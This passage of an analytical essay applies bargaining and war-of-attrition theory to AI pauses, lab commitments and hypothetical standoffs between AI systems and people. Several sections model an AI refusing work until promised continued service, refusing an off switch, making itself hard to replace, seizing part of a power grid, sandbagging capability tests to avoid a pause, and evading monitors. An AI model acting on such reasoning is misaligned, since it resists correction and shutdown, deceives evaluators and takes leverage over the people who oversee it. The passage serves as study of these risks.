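Control of the votes also doesn't cover a company's expenses. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) says observers expect Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it loses billions of dollars. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than ten years of spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

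Commitments to pay for computing make it expensive to delay a release. If Anthropic held back a new model for 90 days, it would still owe those payments, although its older models would continue to bring in money. Outside shareholders can't vote the founders out for waiting, but they can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones, which would make it harder for the company to raise money.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) likewise expects pressure for profits to test the company's founding commitment. The filing shows who can pause a release, but not whether they would do so if the delay were expensive.

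### Institutions that outlive their members

Many standoffs involve institutions rather than individuals, and institutions can be extremely patient. Pope Pius IX refused to accept the loss of Rome when Italy took it in 1870, and so did his successors. The Catholic Church and Italy settled only in 1929, under the fifth pope of the dispute. Most of these popes were old men with a high yearly risk of death, but the Church maintained its position through the deaths of four of them.

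Democratic states can also hold a position for decades. The United States imposed a trade embargo on Cuba in 1962 and kept it for more than half a century, under presidents of both parties. Elections may even have prolonged it, because many Cuban-American voters in Florida opposed concessions.

Financial institutions can also plan for longer than a lifetime. In 1648, a Dutch water board issued a bond with no end date, and in 2015 a successor to the board was still paying interest on it to Yale University. A pension fund invests money for members who may not draw their last payment for 60 years, and new members keep joining. An endowment that earns 5% a year above inflation and spends 4% can continue indefinitely.

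These institutions still discount the future. An endowment that can earn 5% elsewhere loses by waiting for a payment that grows more slowly. But its discount rate depends on the returns it could earn, not on its managers' ages.

An institution's patience also depends on the people who act for it. The executives in the survey worked for companies that could outlive them, yet most would give up some of the company's value to meet a target this quarter. Institutions can reduce this conflict by giving decision-makers long terms, paying them for later results, or appointing trustees who can't profit from a quick deal. A patient institution must also keep its aims as its staff come and go.

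### Calls to slow down

In 2026, some of the strongest demands for delay came from people working in AI. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

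A company that slowed down alone would lose ground that it would mostly keep if everyone slowed down together. The best open-weight model is only 93 days behind the frontier, so a leading company that waited 90 days while its rivals carried on could lose almost its entire lead over that model and fall behind its closest competitors. If all of them waited, their relative positions would change much less, though each would still have to pay for its computing. This helps explain why executives who want a slower pace ask for legislation instead of stopping on their own. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to use its lead to take extra precautions, but notes that current leads last only a few months.

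Governments face the same problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. The paper argues that a moratorium could still serve countries' own interests if they expect to lose more from an uncontrolled superintelligence than they could gain by building one first.

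## Which side a standoff favours

In a standoff, whether over a pause in AI development or the price of a bicycle, the weaker side is the one that loses more from another week of refusal. Time preference, running costs and the risk of removal all contribute to that loss, and they can favour different sides. An AI that doesn't discount the future may still be the weaker party if its operator is likely to replace it within the year.

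### Bargaining with a system that may not last

Suppose an AI and a person divide a surplus by exchanging rapid offers. The AI's discount rate is rA and the person's is rH. A shutdown, replacement or retraining removes the AI at a hazard rate of h a year. If that happens, the AI gets nothing and the person gets a fraction b of the surplus. This extends the case that Binmore and colleagues worked out, in which a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing.

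When offers follow each other quickly, the two sides settle on the split at which both would lose the same amount from a further moment of delay. If the person would lose more, the AI could refuse, and the person would give up a little extra to avoid the wait.

Let x be the AI's share. Delay costs the AI (rA + h)·x a year, because discounting shrinks its share and removal would wipe it out. Delay costs the person rH·(1 − x) in discounting. It also costs the person h·(1 − x − b), because removal would replace a share of 1 − x with b. Setting the two losses equal gives

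x = (rH + h(1 − b))/(rA + rH + 2h)

With no risk of removal, this becomes rH/(rA + rH), the earlier formula for rapid offers. The table shows the AI's share when the person discounts at 6% a year and the AI doesn't discount.

| Hazard rate per year | Removal destroys the surplus (b = 0) | Person keeps half (b = 0.5) | Person keeps everything (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 81% | 75% |
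| 0.1 | 62% | 42% | 23% |
| 0.77 | 52% | 28% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 51% | 27% | 2% |

At a hazard rate of 1.2 a year, the AI's share ranges from 2% to 51%, depending only on what happens to the surplus after the AI is removed. If the person would then keep all of it, they can refuse every offer and wait for the removal, which comes after ten months on average. Waiting is worth 1.2/1.26, or 95%, of the surplus, so the two sides bargain only over the other 5%, and the AI gets about half of that. If removal would destroy the surplus, the AI's share is 51%, because a person who always refused would end up with nothing, just as the AI would.

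The AI's patience hardly matters when the hazard rate is high and the person would keep everything. At a hazard rate of 1.2, discounting at 11.4% a year would reduce the AI's share of the surplus from 2.4% to 2.3%.

The value of b depends on what the two sides are dividing. If they are dividing the use of a data centre, removing the AI leaves the whole data centre to people, so b is close to 1. If they are dividing the profit from a drug that only this AI can make, b is close to 0, at least until another system can make the drug.

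The split also depends on whether removal is a chance event or the person's choice. If it is a chance event, with a hazard rate of 0.01 and b at 0.5, the AI gets 81% of the surplus. If the person could instead remove the AI at any moment and keep half the surplus, they would never accept less than half, so their share would rise from 19% to 50% even if they never removed it.

### When the cheaper side gives in first

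Suppose the buyer in the bicycle dispute is holding out for €220 and the seller for €280, so whoever gives in loses €60 to the other. The seller is no longer moving away. Each day of delay costs the buyer's side €1 and the seller €4.

Random quitting, which Maynard Smith found to be stable between equals, is also an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone) when costs differ. Each side must be indifferent between quitting now and staying another day. Another day costs the seller €4, so the chance that the agent quits that day must be worth €4 to the seller. With €60 at stake, that chance is 4/60, or 6.7%. Another day costs the agent's side only €1, so the seller's daily chance of quitting need only be 1.7%. The agent is therefore four times as likely as the seller to quit on any given day, and gives in first four times out of five, even though delay costs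 the seller more.

Levin (2004) finds this kind of result odd in his lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*. In his example, both sides bear the same costs, but the side that values the prize at 5 wins two-thirds of the time against the side that values it at 10. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls the weaker side's advantage "an implausible prediction".

The same contest also has equilibria in which one side quits immediately because it expects the other never to quit. Either side can be the one that quits, so costs alone don't determine who wins. A convention might determine it, and Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, suggest that competition between people and AI could lead to conventions on sharing resources.

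Most of this uncertainty disappears if there is a small chance that the opponent is obstinate, meaning that they make a fixed demand and refuse anything less (Abreu and Gul, 2000, *Bargaining and Reputation*). An ordinary bargainer can then gain by pretending to be obstinate.

Suppose the buyer's agent and the seller each have a 1% chance of being obstinate. The longer either holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. An agent that wasn't obstinate would quit quickly, so the agent's refusals become convincing sooner. The seller could be sure after 69 days that the agent was obstinate, while the agent would need 276 days to be equally sure about the seller.

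But nobody keeps fighting an opponent who will certainly never yield, so in equilibrium both sides must become certain at the same time that the other is obstinate. This is possible only if the seller gives in at the start with a probability of 97%, which makes a seller who doesn't give in then much more likely to be obstinate. The side with the lower cost of delay now wins almost every time.

Even a patient side can lose by asking for too much. Suppose an AI discounts at 2% a year and a person at 6%, and obstinacy is extremely rare. The AI demands 90% of the surplus and the person demands 50%. If the person gives in, they get 10%, so they lose only 0.6% of the surplus by waiting a year. If the AI gives in, it gets 50%, so it loses 1% by waiting a year. The AI has to concede because it loses more by waiting.

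If the AI demanded 75% instead, it would win against any opposing demand above 25%. Its share under rapid alternating offers is also 75%. Abreu and Gul show that the two theories agree like this when obstinacy is very rare and many fixed demands are possible. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) notes that some delay usually remains when obstinacy is more common, although deadlock is permanent only if both sides are obstinate.

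Costs can also change during a standoff. In Gieczewski's model, conditions shift at random in favour of one side or the other. Each side holds out hoping that conditions will improve for it, and gives in once they become bad enough. If conditions change very slowly, the side with the lower cost relative to its prize wins immediately. A standoff can last longer when the future is uncertain, because there is a realistic chance for each side that the other's costs will rise.

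### Who can live with things as they are

Inside options, the benefits that each side gets while talks continue, also change the split. Let sA and sH be these yearly benefits for the AI and the person, as fractions of the surplus. If an agreement would end these benefits and there is no risk of removal, the AI's share under rapid offers is

(rH + sA − sH)/(rA + rH)

With discount rates of 2% for the AI and 6% for the person, the AI would normally get 75% of the surplus. If the existing situation gives the person a benefit worth 3% of the surplus each year, the AI's share falls to 37.5%. If that benefit is worth 6% a year, the person has no reason to give the AI anything.

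An AI that asks for more freedom is usually in the weaker position in a standoff, because people already have the control they want. A system that already runs without supervision is in the stronger position, because people must act to change that, while the system only has to keep running.

A side that can comfortably wait may still face a threat of force. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) models a negotiation in which either party can try to impose a settlement, for instance through a court or an army. Using force is wasteful, and neither party knows exactly how much the other would lose by it. Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it expects to get more from force than it would from bargaining if force were unavailable. Because force is wasteful, at most one party can be dissatisfied.

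The satisfied party then offers what it thinks the other will probably accept. If it overestimates the other's cost of using force, it offers too little and the talks break down. In disputes over territory, Powell finds that war is least likely when the expected result of fighting is close to the existing division, so equal strength doesn't guarantee peace if one side holds nearly everything.

### Who is growing stronger

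The formulas so far assume that neither side grows stronger while waiting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein examines what happens when one side does. He applies a model of war by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's.

Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and d the fraction of resources the war would destroy. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people, so both can gain by dividing the resources instead, as two rival AIs could.

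Peace is harder to maintain if the AI's chance of winning a war is rising. Suppose there are two rounds, each with 100 units of resources to divide, and the winner of a war in the first round controls the resources in both. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war in the first round and a 70% chance in the second, and a war destroys a fifth of the resources.

If people fight now, they can expect 64 units a round, or 128 over two rounds. If they wait, the AI could let them have all 100 units in the first round, but it would need to leave them only 24 in the second, because by then they could expect only 24 from fighting. Their total would be 124, so they do better to fight now.

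The AI has the opposite incentive. Fighting now is worth 32 units to it over both rounds, while a war in the second round alone would be worth 56, so it should wait even if it gets nothing in the meantime.

Both sides would prefer a permanent division of, say, 70 units for people and 30 for the AI. People would get 140 units in total instead of 128, and the AI 60 instead of 32. But the AI would have no reason to keep this promise once it was stronger. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when both sides know each other's strength exactly.

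An early fight is more likely when people are more patient, because they would be fighting over their position in the second round. If they valued the second round at less than 90% of the first, they would do better to take the 100 units now and accept a poor deal later.

The size of the change matters too. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 60%, people could expect 32 units in the second round and 132 in total, so a peaceful first round would be better than war. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous, partly because they leave less time to find allies or reach an agreement. He recommends limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow.

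A growing AI can't always count on having time to wait, because people may see what is coming and act first. An AI that expects this may attack before they do. The AI gains most from waiting if people don't notice its growth or are too confident to worry about it. Goldstein thinks many people may be so sure AIs will remain docile that they see no need to bargain with them.

Some compromises would change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch weakens an AI in every later dispute, while gaining even a limited right to improve itself gives it some extra power in the next negotiation. Meeting halfway may therefore not produce a stable agreement.

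Goldstein models AIs as a group that can act together, though he does not think they would need a government to do so. People would also have to act together. A government might want to stop a system that its own companies and voters find useful, which gives the system more time.

### Leverage that patience can't replace

A peaceful agreement can still leave people worse off than they were before AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If a powerful AI could take people's land or energy after talks failed, people might accept a deal that is worse than their life before AI.

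According to the paper, people can have two sources of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI may depend on what they supply, such as labour or chips, and they may be able to harm it if bargaining fails. People can stay as well off as before only if their combined leverage exceeds the share of resources they need.

Suppose people need 30% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Without their help, the AI would lose 25% of its output, and people could destroy another 10%. This gives people 35% leverage in total, so an agreement that protects their standard of living is possible. If robots later reduce the AI's dependence on people to 5%, people's leverage falls to 15%. The AI would then reject any agreement that gives people the 30% they need.

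In this model, patience is part of the AI's bargaining power, along with speed and the ability to make commitments, and it affects which of the possible agreements the two sides reach. An AI with very strong bargaining power could push people below their old standard of living, even while fully dependent on them, by paying them only enough to keep them working. But once both kinds of leverage are gone, human patience cannot restore a good agreement.

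The paper assumes, without showing, that AIs will become more independent and better at bargaining as they become more capable. New kinds of human work could keep AIs dependent on people. An AI might also be able to get everything it wants without taking anything from people. The paper accepts this possibility, but notes that an AI could harm people without starting a war, by outbidding them for land and energy.

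### A purchasing agent and a human seller

When a buyer uses an agent to bargain for a bicycle, the risk that the agent will be replaced hardly affects the bargain. If the agent stops working, the buyer can start another and continue from the same offer. The bargain depends on how much the buyer loses by going without the bicycle.

Suppose the seller is moving away at the end of the month after all, has no other interested buyer and can't take the bicycle along. The agent's side can wait until then. Levin explains that a known deadline is damaging in a war of attrition because a side that must quit by a certain date will lose on that date, so it does better to quit at the start than to hold out for nothing. The seller should therefore accept the €220 now.

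If the buyer needs the bicycle to get to work and the seller is in no hurry, the costs might be reversed, with delay costing the buyer's side €4 a day and the seller €1. If both sides were equally likely to be obstinate, the buyer's agent would then almost certainly have to give in.

A fixed price limit can make up for this disadvantage. An agent programmed never to pay more than €220 is the kind of obstinate bargainer that Abreu and Gul describe. Suppose the seller thinks there is an even chance that the limit is real, while the buyer's side thinks there is only a 1% chance that the seller is equally inflexible. There is then an 84% chance that the seller gives in at the start, even though delay costs the buyer's side four times as much.

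Muthoo explains that a commitment works better the harder it is to abandon. A limit that the buyer can change with one tap on a phone is therefore a weak commitment. A company that requires board approval to raise its agent's limit has made a stronger commitment. But if the seller's agent has an equally rigid minimum price above that limit, there will be no sale.

### A deployed model and its developer

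Suppose a model openly refuses some of its work until its developer promises to keep it in service. If a new model could do the same work, the developer would keep the whole surplus after replacing the old one. With the hazard rate of 0.77 estimated for Claude models and the discount rates in the table, the refusing model would get about 4% of the surplus.

If the developer can replace the model immediately, even this overstates the model's share. The developer could have the whole surplus without a deal, so it has no reason to offer anything.

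The refusal might also cost the developer money. If the lost business amounted to half the surplus each year, the model's share under the formula would rise from 4% to 35%, because the developer would now have a large running cost. But this applies only if the developer can't replace the model at will. If it can, the lost business gives it more reason to do so quickly.

A published retirement date further weakens the model's bargaining position, just as moving day weakens the bicycle seller's. The developer knows when the standoff will end and can wait if the date is close.

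A model could improve its position by becoming hard to replace. If the hazard rate fell to 0.01 and removing the model would destroy half the surplus, its share would rise to 81%, or to 50% if the developer could still switch it off at will. The model would be no more patient than before. The strongest part of Yampolskiy's argument is that a system can gain far more by making people dependent on it than by outliving them.

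Developers must also consider which models will spread. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes a population in which models that keep more resources multiply faster. Suppose aligned models leave 20% of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave none, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones. Each one caught must lose at least 40% of its resources, or the misaligned models will grow faster and begin to take over. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as misaligned models spread.

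### A self-funding system and a government

Suppose a system pays for its own server by selling its work. The government orders it to accept an off switch, and it refuses. As long as the system keeps running without one, it is achieving its goal, so the government has to act to change the situation.

Delay may still favour the government, since falling prices for AI work could push the system's income below its rent within months, as in the earlier example. A government that can tolerate the system until then may not need to concede anything. If the system is improving quickly, though, delay gives it more money and power, and the government should act while it still can.

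The government can act sooner if it controls something the system needs, such as the data centre or the bank that handles its payments. But the system may be able to move to another country. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, suppliers that can replace one another gain nothing from bargaining, however much the AI depends on what they sell. Governments that compete to host the system could therefore lose the leverage they would have if they acted together.

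The balance changes again if the system has taken control of part of an electricity grid. Removing the system could then harm people, which makes b negative. If the harm equals the value of the surplus, b is −1, and an AI with no time preference gets the whole surplus at any hazard rate. The risk of an accidental shutdown would then put pressure on the government instead of the system. To escape it, the government would need another way to run the grid, which would be much easier to prepare before the dispute began.

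A partial concession might help. In Gieczewski's model, giving up part of the prize is worthwhile if it reduces the opponent's reason to fight more than one's own. This can't work with a sum of money that both sides value equally. But if the system badly wanted a guarantee that its files would be preserved, and the government cared mainly about the off switch, the government could offer the guarantee and keep insisting on the switch. Offering more computing power would be riskier, because the system could use it to become stronger.

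### A state that pauses AI development

A pause can remove an AI's main reason to wait. In the two-round example, people had reason to fight early because the AI's chance of winning would rise from 20% to 70%. If a pause keeps it at 20%, neither side has to fear that the other will grow stronger. People can then expect 64 units from fighting in either round, while a peaceful division can give them up to 84.

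A pause in AI development works only if it stops AI systems from becoming more powerful. Existing systems might still gain money, influence or better tools while developers train no new models. An AI that expects a pause might also act before the pause begins, since its chances of success will not improve afterwards.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds that people should halt development when the next agreement with AI would leave them worse off than the present one. Halting may mean losing benefits that both sides could have shared. A promise the AI couldn't later break would prevent this loss, but people would have to secure it while they still had leverage. A pause is therefore worth more if a state uses the time to develop ways of enforcing such promises.

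A rule that starts a pause when AI reaches a certain level of ability also gives any system whose goals favour continuing, whether or not it is aligned with people, a reason to perform badly on the tests. If testers would catch the deception 60% of the time, the system would still benefit on average from hiding its ability as long as the loss from doing so was less than 40% of what it would gain by continuing. The state could then learn little from poor test results about whether to start the pause.

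The state must also consider its rivals. Suppose two countries each control half of a disputed resource, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. In the model Goldstein uses, a country prefers war to the existing division once its chance of winning exceeds 62.5%. If one country pauses while its rival keeps building military AI, the rival's chance of winning could pass this threshold. Like the people in the two-round example, the pausing country would then have reason to bargain or fight before its rival became stronger.

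If both countries paused, the balance between them would stay roughly the same, as it does between companies that slow down together. Neither would then have to match the other's patience, because neither would gain on the other during the pause.
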